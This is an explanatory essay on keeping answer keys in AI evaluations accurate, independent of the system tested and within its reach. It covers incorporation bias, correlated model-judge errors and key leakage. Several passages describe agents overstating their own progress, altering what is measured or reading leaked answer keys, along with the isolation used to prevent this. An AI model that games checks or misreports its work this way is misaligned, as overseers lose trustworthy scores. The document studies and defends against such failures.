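# Establishing ground truth in AI evaluations independently of the system being tested

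## The different values an evaluation can call the truth

In an AI evaluation, an experimenter gives an artificial intelligence system questions or tasks, compares its answers or actions with the ones the experimenter takes to be correct, and reports the comparison as a score. Researchers usually call the correct ones the *ground truth*. Despite the name, this is in practice a stored record of what somebody measured, learned from an expert, or looked up in a database. Sometimes the record traces back to the system being tested. A score is only as good as the experimenter's grounds for that record, and a low score is evidence of poor reasoning only if the system had some way to arrive at the right answer.

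*System* here means the AI model or agent being evaluated, together with its tools. An agent is a model that acts in several steps, for instance by querying a database before it replies.

### Where the terms come from

"Ground truth" spread to computer science from remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface with instruments on aircraft and satellites. *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) traces the phrase to military reconnaissance. It appears in documents from early 1964 in the CIA's archive. One defines it in a footnote, while another, five weeks older, uses it without explanation. The earliest civilian use in print dates from 1965. An analyst sees what looks like a tank or a field of wheat in an aerial image, and someone on the ground goes to check.

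Doubts about the phrase are nearly as old. In *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, Hoffer (1971) reported that the term had fallen out of favour, partly because mistakes in collecting the data could make the "truth" false. He preferred "surface observations". His advice had little effect. Woodhouse counted about 6,000 remote-sensing articles that use the term and more than 27,000 in other disciplines, mostly in computer science and engineering.

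The term "reference standard" comes from diagnostic medicine, where researchers judge a new test (the *index test*) by comparing it with another way of finding out whether the patient has the disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting such studies, defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and keeps "gold standard" for a reference that makes no errors. "Reference standard" is the more modest term, since the best available method can still be wrong. Writers on medical AI now use both "reference standard" and "ground truth". *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing endometriosis with AI, explains a model's ground truth as the reference standard behind the labels in its training data.

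### A stock count

An experimenter asks an agent how many units of a product a warehouse has in stock. The shelf holds 40. The database shows 38, because customers returned two units and nobody logged the returns. Before the test, the experimenter counted the units on the shelf and entered 40 in the *answer key*, the list of reference values for the test's items. The agent queries the database and answers 38.

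The *true value* is what is actually the case, whether or not anyone in the evaluation knows it. Here it is 40. The *reference value* is the experimenter's best estimate of the true value, which the experimenter uses to score the answer. It is also 40, but only because the experimenter counted correctly. If the experimenter had miscounted and entered 41, an agent that answered 40 would have lost the point.

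Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes between these two values. Woodhouse cites a 1994 international standard that uses an "accepted reference value" in place of the true value, because it may be impossible to know the true value exactly. He argues that "ground truth" is a colloquial name for this accepted reference value. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) also has separate entries for true, conventional and reference values, although it counts true values as a special case of reference values. In this report, "reference value" always means the value used for scoring.

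*Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) observes that assessments of remote-sensing classifications typically assume perfect reference data. This assumption rarely holds, and errors in the reference data can make apparent accuracy very different from true accuracy. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical AI, also warns that a model may look accurate because it reproduces the bias in the historical diagnoses used as its labels. Similarly, if the experimenter had filled in the answer key from the warehouse database, the agent's answer of 38 would have been marked correct because the key would have contained the same mistake.

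A reference value can also be an accurate measurement of the wrong thing. Woodhouse's best example is a study by Ryan and colleagues of albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, in Greenland. Researchers had been checking satellite readings against weather stations on the ice. A station's instrument covers at most about 350 square metres, while a satellite pixel covers about 214,000. Ryan and colleagues flew a drone to map the variation inside single pixels, and found that the stations overstated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10 percent. Researchers had often blamed the satellite for the discrepancy because they treated the station reading as ground truth. The satellite was the better guide for climate models, which need the figure for the larger area. In the warehouse example, the equivalent mistake would be to use an accurate count of one shelf as the answer key for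 a question about the whole building.

A *declared value* is a value the experimenter asserts, in the key or in the prompt, considered apart from any evidence for it. Without the hand count, the 40 in the key is only a declared value, and so is 45 if the prompt tells the agent that the warehouse has 45 units. Metrology has a similar, accepted concept called the conventional value, which NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, defines as one "attributed by agreement to a quantity for a given purpose". Agreement may serve the purpose very well, but it doesn't change how many units are in the warehouse. *Benchmark fiat* is the flawed practice in which a benchmark (a standard set of test items) treats an answer as correct because its makers declared it so, without adequate support or without evidence the system could use.

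The agent ought to have given the *evidence-supported answer*, the one best supported by the admissible evidence, which may differ from the true value. *Admissible evidence* is information that bears on the question and that the agent had, or could have obtained by permitted means, before it answered. Information reaches an agent through *channels*: documents, databases, sensors, tools and its training data. One way to find the evidence-supported answer is to imagine an *ideal observer*, a hypothetical reasoner that makes the best possible use of exactly the evidence the agent had. Given only the database, such an observer would answer 38. It might warn that stock records drift, but it would have no reason to prefer 40 without some sign of which way this record had drifted.

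The system's answer is another separate value. Here it also happens to be 38. An agent that swapped the digits and reported 83 would be wrong about both the shelf and its evidence.

### What an evaluation item consists of

An evaluation item has four parts: a question, the evidence available to the system, a reference value and a scoring rule. Experimenters tend to publish the question and the reference value carefully but leave the evidence and the scoring rule vague, even though changing any of the four can change the result.

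The question determines which quantity the answer must match, and at what time. The true answer to "How many units does the database show?" is 38, but that is not the true answer to "How many units are in stock?" Timing matters because a single sale between the hand count and the query makes the answer key wrong. Hoffer found that a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the flight overhead was critical in work on water temperature, and Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to state the interval between the index test and the reference standard.

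The evidence a system uses has to be separate from the reference value used to score it. Spivey and Huang (2026) make this separation in *BeTaL-GBI* for a software gate that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. The gate consults evidence and a policy while it runs, and they use the reference only afterwards, for scoring. When they randomly shuffled all 512 reference actions, none of the gate's 512 verdicts changed, so the gate was not using the reference. The tasks were synthetic and no language model took part. Spivey and Huang acknowledge that the check does not show whether the reference is true of the real world.

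The scoring rule turns the comparison into a number. An answer of 38 scores zero under exact match, but it would pass under a rule that accepts any answer within two units, even though the shelf, key and agent are the same.

### Three verdicts on the same answer

Here *t* is the true value, *r* is the reference value, *e* is the evidence-supported answer and *a* is the system's answer. An exact-match rule awards 1 if *a* = *r* and 0 otherwise, but this match is useful only as a proxy for another comparison. A warehouse manager wants to know whether *a* = *t*, and a researcher who studies reasoning wants to know whether *a* = *e*. The score measures what the manager wants to know if *r* = *t*, and what the researcher wants to know if *r* = *e*. In the table, the agent answers 38 every time.

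| Set-up | True value (*t*) | Reference value (*r*) | Evidence-supported answer (*e*) | Score for "38" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has only the database; key comes from the hand count | 40 | 40 | 38 | 0 |
| Agent can also open the count log; key comes from the hand count | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Agent has only the database; experimenter copies the key from the agent's report | 40 | 38 | 38 | 1 |

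If the agent had access only to the database, the zero is fair to the manager, who would have received a wrong figure. It isn't evidence of bad reasoning, since an ideal observer with the same access would have lost the same point. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls a system truthful if its statements match the world and honest if they match its beliefs. Because perfect truthfulness is out of reach, the paper proposes that systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as "unacceptably likely to be false". An agent that reports 38 from the only record it has states a falsehood, but calling it negligent would be harsh.

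If the agent can also open the count log, the best-supported answer becomes 40. The log is the warehouse's own record of shelf counts by its staff, separate from the experimenter's count and from the key. Its latest entry, from the same morning, is 40, and no units have come or gone since. An agent that answers 38 from the database without opening the log can now more plausibly be called negligent. It still scores 0, as it did when it had no log to check, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two situations.

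If the experimenter copies the answer key from the agent's report, a report of 38 scores 1, and so would a report of 12 or 400. The score would be the same even if the shelf were empty, because the experimenter is comparing the report with itself.

### From a score to a claim about a system

The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes the output of any evaluation as a *response matrix*, with a row for each system, a column for each item, and cells that record how each system did on each item, often as 1 or 0. Averaging along a row gives the system's familiar percentage score. The book treats conclusions drawn from these results as inferences whose assumptions can fail.

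In the stock example, suppose the database is right about 90 of 100 items, and an agent with no other source copies every figure faithfully. The agent scores 90 percent against a correct answer key. That is a fair estimate of how often this agent would give this manager a correct figure, but it is ten points too low as an estimate of how accurately the agent reads a database. Applying the 90 percent to another warehouse also requires assuming that the records there are wrong about as often.

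Truong and Koyejo point out that on agent benchmarks a row usually stands for a model plus its *scaffold*, the surrounding software that shapes how the model searches, uses tools and recovers from errors. If the scaffold never gives the model access to the count log, a low score partly reflects the scaffold. This is why the definition of *system* includes the tools.

An agent can give the correct answer, 40, by luck. An experimenter can test for this with a *verified counterfactual*, an edited version of the item's evidence for which someone has independently checked the correct response. If the count log is edited to show 52, and 52 is the answer the edited records support, an agent that follows its evidence should change its answer to 52.

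### Independence and access

*Independence* means that the system does not produce, alter or read the reference value. The idea appeared early in remote sensing. *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment*, a study that used images from the American Landsat satellites, identifies a method for determining the ground truth independently of the remote-sensing data as the key factor in any accuracy assessment. In the medical checklist, Bossuyt and colleagues ask whether the people reading the index test could see the reference results, and whether the people establishing the reference could see the index test results. In the warehouse, the agent should not see the key, and whoever counts the shelf should not hear the agent's answer first, because a person who expects 38 may well stop counting at 38.

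*Access* requires that the system can reach enough evidence to settle the question. The agent with only the database lacks access, however carefully it works. The agent with the count log has access even if it never opens the log, because the requirement concerns what the system could have consulted.

Independence depends on the system's relation to the answer key, while access depends on its relation to the facts, so a test can have one without the other. The hand count is independent of an agent that can see only a faulty database, but that agent lacks access to the facts. An agent with the count log, the database and a camera over the shelf has access, but the test is worthless if the experimenter uses the agent's own report as the key. Increasing access can also compromise independence, since an experimenter who gives the agent more of the warehouse's files may leave the answer key among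 them.

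## Keeping the reference value independent of the system

An answer key can lose its independence from the system in three ways. The experimenter may take a reference value from the system's own output, as when a clerk fills in the stock figures from the agent's report. The system may be able to change what the experimenter measures. For example, an agent that reports 38 units when the shelf holds 40 could ship two before anyone counts them, if it can also order shipments. Or the system may be able to read the key, or the verdict on its answer, before that answer is final. Each can raise the score without making the agent any better at working out the stock.

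### When the system's output enters the reference

In diagnostic medicine, *incorporation bias* occurs when the test being evaluated forms part of the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study by Mater and colleagues, which measured how well X-rays and CT scans reveal a faulty shunt, a device that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the clinicians' decision to operate on the shunt. Clinicians often consult the scans when they make this decision, so the scans and the reference would agree partly because the scans had influenced the reference. The bias inflates both sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the test flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears).

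A milder version arises when the person who reads the reference test knows the index result. A radiologist who has heard that the ultrasound was positive may search the follow-up images harder for a clot. Researchers can avoid both problems by establishing the reference without using the index test and blinding whoever does so to its result, but they often neglect this. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, found that in 10 of them the reference standard included a rival blood test that was itself being compared. Only two of the 18 reported anything about blinding. Statistics can't repair this afterwards. In *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of a practice in traditional Chinese medicine, the appearance of the tongue may have helped to define the syndromes it was supposed to detect,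 and the review concludes that "no meta-analytic adjustment can restore the missing independence".

A reference can lose its independence when people label data with a model's suggestions on the screen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotations from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and a label entered the reference if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted them heavily, and the model's measured performance rose significantly when it was scored against labels made with its help. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason, since the annotators with suggestions were no faster than the others and no more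 likely to fail the comprehension questions.

Expertise doesn't prevent the effect either. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators agreed with the model 43.9% of the time on average when they worked alone, and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Some of those suggestions may have been good and ones the experts would otherwise have missed. The labels alone don't show whether this happened, because better labelling and simple deference would both raise the model's score.

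Blinding the annotators would solve this problem, but their readings can still share the model's errors. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the reference was a clinician's reading of the same image that the model received. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no sign that a model's output had influenced any of these readings, so there was no incorporation bias in the strict sense. But the clinician and the model will both miss a lesion that doesn't show up on the image. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the lesions visible under a microscope.

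In their example, a model matches 90% of the clinicians' positive readings and 98% of their negative ones, and has no other information about the disease. Its sensitivity to the disease itself is then 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26%. This is a scenario rather than an estimate, since a real model might detect lesions that clinicians overlook, or miss more of them. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against readings of the same images and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that two specialists read blind. The two studies also differed in their patients and design, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap. A reference drawn from information that the model did not use removes the shared blind spot.

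### How agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose two graders answer a set of yes/no items. One is wrong on a share *x* of them, the other on a share *y*, and both are wrong on a share *z*. Adding *x* and *y* counts the joint errors twice, so at least one grader errs on *x* + *y* − *z* of the items, and both are right on 1 − *x* − *y* + *z*. They also agree when both are wrong, since a yes/no item has only one wrong answer. Therefore:

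agreement = 1 − *x* − *y* + 2*z*

If each grader is wrong on 10% of the items and their errors are independent, *z* is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The table shows what happens as the graders share more of their mistakes while each stays right on 90% of the items.

| Share of items both get wrong (*z*) | Agreement | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 5.6% |
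| 0.08 | 96% | 8.3% |

An agreed answer is wrong about one time in 82 at *z* = 0.01 and one time in 12 at *z* = 0.08. The second rate is hardly better than that of a single grader. With more than two possible answers, graders can both be wrong and still disagree, so fewer joint errors produce agreement.

The same arithmetic applies when one "grader" is the system and the other is whoever wrote the answer key, because the score is how often they agree. A system that is right on 90% of the items scores 82% against a key that is also 90% accurate but has independent errors, and 96% against an equally accurate key that shares most of the system's mistakes. The score overstates accuracy whenever the system repeats more than half of the key's errors.

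An answer key that isn't independent of the systems being tested distorts comparisons between them most. Two systems with the same accuracy can score 14 points apart if one of them is closely related to the model that wrote the key. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar pattern in simulated medical tests. An imperfect reference did fairly little damage to the estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests, except when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not.

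### Model judges and their shared mistakes

Experimenters now often have a language model grade the answers, because people are slow and expensive. Some use a panel of these *model judges* and treat a majority verdict as strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much evidence such a majority provides. They gave five open models two prompts each, which made ten judges, and had them choose the better response in 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. The judges' errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.21. A panel of *n* judges is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these ten provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges.

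Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Mixing companies did not help, as errors correlated at 0.42 between strong judges from different providers and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. Weak and strong judges shared far fewer errors. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was still slightly more accurate than that of the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%).

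Some of this correlation might come from the labels, since a wrong label makes every judge that was right appear to err. Hossain and colleagues checked this by flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels at random, which moved the correlation among the ten open judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. This result is less reassuring for the strongest judges, which disagree with the labels on only about 8% of pairs, so a few bad labels could account for a large part of their apparent joint errors.

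Other studies also find shared errors, but not always for the same reasons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, however, sharing a provider made little difference among the strong judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how language models and another kind of judge, called a decision model, mark work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper's data can't separate the possible causes, which include shared training material, overly literal reading, and conventions the human raters followed that weren't in the rubric.

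A model that judges its own answers may also show *self-preference*, a tendency to favour its own output. This is hard to measure, since a good model may rate its answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold judgments" of their quality.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found another confound: a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and may choose its own more or less by chance. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, kept the question and the competing answer the same, and measured how much the judge's preference fell. Across reproductions of four earlier experiments, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured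 self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its own wrong answers on a reading test an average vote probability of 33.5%, but gave other models' wrong answers a higher one. Some real bias remained, as with Gemma 2 9B, whose measured self-preference on a set of open-ended requests fell from 43.5% to 22.9 points above the control.

A panel of three other models produced the gold judgments for the open-ended requests. Those models may share errors with the judge, so the estimate of the remaining bias is best treated as approximate. Stopping models from grading their own work is still sensible because it is easy to do. But that rule would allow a judge from another company that makes the same mistakes, and on this evidence shared mistakes are the larger problem.

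### Graders inside and outside the transcript

An agent that works for hours without supervision needs a way to tell whether its last change was an improvement, and the easiest evidence to use is its own account of the work. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what happens when the grader sees only what the agent has produced. They asked an agent to increase sign-ups on a small website. A simulator counted sign-ups among a fixed group of artificial visitors, using four features of the live page, such as its size and the number of steps in the form.

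The agent, its tools and the task stayed the same, and only the gate that accepted or rejected each change varied. The first gate accepted every change the agent reported as an improvement. The second was a stronger model that read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, but could not see the sign-up count. The third accepted a change only if the count rose. Each gate was used in three runs, with six rounds of changes per run. The site averaged 33.3 sign-ups at the start.

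| Gate | Accepted changes that did not raise sign-ups | Real improvements rejected | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 0% | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the files | 44% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| Simulator's count | 0% (by design) | 0% | 113.0 |

The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, including the 56% in which sign-ups stayed level or fell. The stronger model was more critical, but it erred in both directions. For example, it approved a styled banner with a list of benefits, after which sign-ups dropped by 23.

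Park and Choi also ran a task on which they expected the gap to vanish. Success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model now accepted no unproductive changes. The gate that relied on the agent's report still accepted every change, half of which were unproductive. A grader, like the system, needs access to the facts. The model could grade competently when the files contained them, but on the main task they did not, and even an ideal observer with only the files couldn't have known how these visitors would respond.

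The study is a pilot with one agent model and three runs per arrangement, and the size of the gap depends on how Park and Choi programmed the visitors. They also changed their definition of false progress. The definition they registered counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and under it all three gates score zero, because every bad change on the main task made things worse. Counting harmful changes too seems right, but they decided to do so only after registering their hypotheses. The simulator had a flaw too, which shows that an independent count, like the weather stations in Greenland, can measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed the email verification step, the count rose by 7, but the stronger model rejected the change on the ground that it would only inflate unverified sign-ups. A site owner might well have agreed with the model.

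Letting a model judge inspect the evidence itself does not stop an unsupported claim from changing its verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied four model judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files in the workspace where another agent had worked. They used five datasets with automatic checks that established success or failure independently of the judge. Each judge graded an item three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then graded the item three more times with one sentence added to its instructions, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The sentence included no evidence, but adding it overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one run, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred but still failed the agent.

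This closely resembles the case of the radiologist who knows the ultrasound result. More investigation didn't protect the two Claude judges, whose verdicts flipped more often in runs where they took more steps. A panel of models classified 67 to 75% of their harmful reversals as over-trust, meaning the judge reached the correct conclusion and then abandoned it to match the note. That breakdown is less reliable than the 40% figure because one of the two Claude judges also sat on the panel and broke its ties.

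A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Blinding the judge would be cleaner but is difficult, because an agent's own announcements of success normally appear in the middle of its transcript. When Brown and colleagues placed the note there, it kept roughly half of its effect.

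Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge that writes its marking criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. They separated the two steps because a model that writes and applies criteria in one go tends to fit them to the agent's behaviour. The judge then gives screenshots precedence over the agent's claims. Against human labels, it wrongly passed 1 to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. The earlier judges were built on older models, so the design may not account for all of the improvement.

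### Readable evidence and hidden verdicts

Grading without relying on the agent's own account achieves little if the agent can access the grader's records. A sound setup gives the agent read-only access to the evidence and no access to the verdict.

The agent needs to read the evidence, but if it can also edit the evidence, its guesses may be mistaken for facts. If it enters a guess of 38 in the count log, for example, the experimenter, or the agent itself an hour later, may take that number for an actual count. Some tasks, such as restocking shelves, require the agent to change things. The experimenter can then let it change the shelf while keeping the counting procedure and a copy of the starting records where it cannot alter them.

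The answer key has to stay hidden because an agent that sees it can copy it, and a high score is then no evidence of how the agent would do on items that have no key. Feedback can leak the key too. An agent that is told its answer to a yes/no item is wrong knows the right answer and can give it if allowed a second try. An experimenter who wants to find out what the agent could work out should therefore give feedback only after the agent's final answer.

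Park and Choi enforced this separation by running the agent and the simulator in separate containers (isolated software environments) on networks with no route between them. The simulator could read the agent's live page but not edit it, and it kept the sign-up records where the agent could not access them. To test the barrier, they placed a secret string on the simulator's side and began a run only after the trusted host computer had fetched the string and the agent had tried and failed to do so. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every round and never found it. Spivey and Huang's shuffling test, in which scrambling the reference values left every verdict unchanged, is a useful addition because it can reveal dependence on the key even when no one knows how it arises.

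Leaks through web search are much harder to prevent. In 2025, researchers at the company Scale AI reported that agents with search tools, when tested on well-known public question sets, sometimes found copies of the questions online with the answers attached. The answers were on a public site that hosts datasets, so the agents could find them by ordinary searching. Turning off search would keep these answers from the agent but could also remove the evidence it needs to answer the questions. A narrower measure is to block sites known to host the answers and inspect the log of pages the agent opened. Even then, smaller clues can remain, such as file metadata that shows which record an experimenter edited.

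### When the system outperforms its graders

One objection is that full independence becomes impossible once models are better than the people who grade them. Models would then give the most accurate answers, and an experimenter who refused to use them would be choosing a less accurate answer key for the sake of independence.

A grader need not be more capable than the system if it has better access to the facts. Someone who counts the items on a shelf can correct an agent that is better in every other way. In Park and Choi's experiment, a simple formula with access to the sign-ups was a better gate than a strong model without that access. Some of the dental studies in Alkhattab and Bokhary's review took their labels from treatment outcomes three or nine years later, which required time more than skill. Many answers are also easier to check than to find. For example, anyone who can multiply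 can confirm the factors of a large number.

A less accurate grader can also be more useful than a better one. Suppose the system is wrong on 10% of yes/no items, and human graders are wrong on 20%, independently of the system. Agreement is 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 + 2 × 0.02 = 74%, which badly understates the system. But if the experimenter knows the graders' error rate, the formula can run backwards:

*x* = (1 − agreement − *y*) / (1 − 2*y*) = (1 − 0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.10

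This recovers the system's true error rate. If a related model writes the key instead and is wrong on only 5% of the items, all of which the system also gets wrong, the score is 95%. That is closer to the true 90% than before, but too high. The experimenter can't correct it without knowing *z*, which only a better reference can reveal. The weaker graders were more useful because their errors were independent of the system's and their error rate was known.

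How much this helps in practice depends on how independent human errors are of a model's. They may not be fully independent, because models learn from human writing and some items mislead everyone. The method also fails if the graders do no better than chance, since 1 − 2*y* is then zero. The objection therefore holds for questions where nobody can observe the outcome, check the answer or grade with reasonably independent errors. It is hardest to answer when the fact concerns the system itself, as with beliefs that an experimenter elicits from it. Models can still help build a key. For instance, they can search it for errors, provided that someone confirms each one in another way.

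### Evaluation without an answer key

Several researchers have tried to do without reference values altogether. Disagreement between two judges gives some information about their errors, since they can't both be right. Rearranging the earlier formula gives *x* + *y* = 1 − agreement + 2*z*, and because *z* can't be negative, the two error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement. In the earlier example, the error rates add up to 20%. If the errors are independent, the judges disagree on 18% of the items, so the minimum is close to the true total. If the judges share most of their mistakes, they disagree on only 4%, and the minimum is far below the true total.

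Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this kind of reasoning into an alarm. In his example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each graded 25 pairs of responses as a win for one side, a win for the other or a tie. He checked every possible count of the three verdicts in the unknown answer key and found none that would allow both graders to be more than 50% correct on each verdict. He could therefore prove, without knowing any correct answer, that at least one grader had failed to meet that standard. If a correct key exists, the alarm raises no false positives, but it can't identify which grader is at fault. It also doesn't go off if both make the same mistake. Adding a proposed answer key as another grader doesn't solve this problem, since the key may contain the same mistake.

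If two judges reversed all their answers to a set of yes/no items, they would agree as often as before. Agreement alone therefore can't distinguish judges who are right on 90% of items from judges who are wrong on 90%.

More judges allow a stronger method, which Corrada-Emmanuel traces to the "agreement equations" of Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014). If three judges make independent errors and each does better than chance, their three pairwise agreement rates determine all three error rates. For judges with the same error rate *x*, independence gives (1 − 2*x*)² = 2 × agreement − 1. An agreement of 82% then yields *x* = 0.10, which is correct in the running example. But if the judges share mistakes and each pair agrees on 96% of items, the same calculation yields an error rate of about 2% when the true rate is still 10%, and this discrepancy cannot be detected from the judges' answers.

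de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, replaces agreement with a kind of cross-examination. For each item, the judge must produce a similar item that it takes to have the same label. A verifier then picks one of two challenges at random, each of which tests a different sense in which the two items match. De Wynter proves that a judge with no real knowledge of the labels survives *r* rounds with a probability of (1/4)^*r*, which is about 1.6% after three rounds. The proof assumes that a rubric, together with a rule for combining its criteria, fully determines the correct label. If the experimenter has to make up the rubric, the guarantee applies to that rubric and not to the facts. In the warehouse, a rubric that defined the stock as whatever the database shows would certify a judge that marks 38 as correct.

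These methods can expose inconsistency and bluffing, but they miss mistakes that all the judges share or that are built into the rubric. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges have in common. Even 100 independently checked items can be informative, since they will contain about eight joint errors if *z* is 0.08. Without that check, a joint error looks exactly like two correct answers.

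## Whether the system could have reached the answer

An answer key can be accurate and independent of the system and still give a misleading score, as when the agent with only the warehouse database lost a point for answering 38. Requiring that the system have access to the information needed to reach the answer keeps an experimenter from mistaking such a loss for poor reasoning.

### The argument for access

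The argument has three premises.

1. People read a score as a claim about competence. Someone who hears that an agent scored 70% on stock questions expects it to do about as well on similar questions elsewhere.
2. Competence at answering questions is a way of responding to evidence. The agent can't respond to the shelf itself, only to what its channels deliver. Its competence is therefore a rule, possibly a very complicated one, that leads from evidence to answers.
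3. If two situations present the same evidence but have different keys, no rule can succeed in both.

Suppose two warehouses have databases that both show 38 units, but one has 38 on the shelf and the other has 40. If an agent can see nothing else that distinguishes the warehouses, no single answer is right in both. Guessing at random doesn't help. If the agent answers 38 with probability *p*, it can answer 40 with a probability of at most 1 − *p*, so its chances of success in the two warehouses add up to at most 1. A wrong answer in the warehouse with 40 units is therefore not evidence of incompetence, because a competent agent could make the same mistake.

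The premise most open to doubt is that competence is a way of responding to evidence. An agent that adds two to every figure in the database would be right every time in a warehouse where two returns always go unlogged. Whether this is competence depends on where the rule came from. If the agent learned from past records that this warehouse never logs returns, it had evidence for the correction and therefore had access to the answer. If it adds two everywhere, it was right here by luck and will do badly in other warehouses.

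A well-known case from ethics tests the same premise. Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) describes a doctor, Jill, who must choose between three drugs for her patient John. The first will relieve his condition without curing it. One of the other two will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot find out which is which. She should clearly prescribe the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

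Philosophers would say that Jill ought to prescribe the cure by a *fact-relative* standard, but the drug that only relieves the condition by an *evidence-relative* one. An examiner who graded doctors by the facts would fail Jill and pass a colleague who gambled on one of the other drugs and happened to pick the cure. Most people would rather be treated by Jill, which supports the premise.

The case also shows that the best response to the evidence can be one that is certain not to be the best given all the facts. In a test, "cannot tell" is often such a response. When an agent is asked how many units are on a shelf, "cannot tell" is never the true count, but it may be the best answer the agent can give.

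Unlike Jill's choice, many are hard to work out. Fred Feldman, who retells the case, argues that utilitarians can't answer the charge that their theory is impractical by telling people to maximise expected utility. Any evidence-relative standard faces a similar difficulty, since an ideal observer may see what the evidence supports when a real agent can't. Even with access to the answer, an agent may fail to find it if the count log holds it in 10,000 badly formatted lines, and that failure shows a real limit on the agent's competence.

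People find it hard to keep the two standards apart. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported what they called *outcome bias*: people rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the decision turned out well, even though the decision maker had known the same things either way. An experimenter who infers poor reasoning from a column of zero scores may be making the same mistake. Outcomes are sometimes relevant, however. If nobody recorded what a doctor knew, a patient's death is some evidence that the doctor overlooked something. Experimenters have less need for such evidence because they usually choose what the system can see and can record it.

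### Users who need the truth, and agents that should look further

Even if the warehouse manager has no use for a well-supported wrong figure, it helps her to know which answers the agent could not have got right. Suppose the database is wrong about 10 of 100 items, and two agents that rely on it score 88 and 85. Their totals of 12 and 15 mistakes look similar, but if both missed all ten of those items, the first agent made two avoidable mistakes and the second made five. If she uses the first agent, better record-keeping could raise its score by up to ten points, while improving the agent could raise it by at most two.

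A good agent should look for evidence it lacks, and one that ignores an available count log should lose the point. But before taking the point away, the experimenter has to show that the evidence existed, that the agent had the permissions and time to find it, and that it had some reason to look.

Sometimes a system can get the missing evidence only by asking the user. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 test cases in which an assistant has conflicting memories about a user and the request leaves out the detail that would resolve the conflict. For example, the user might prefer different restaurants with different people but not say who is coming. Since no single answer is correct, Yang and colleagues grade the assistant's behaviour, including whether it notices the conflict, expresses suitable doubt and asks for the missing detail. The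 five models they tested were better at noticing conflicts than at asking useful questions about them.

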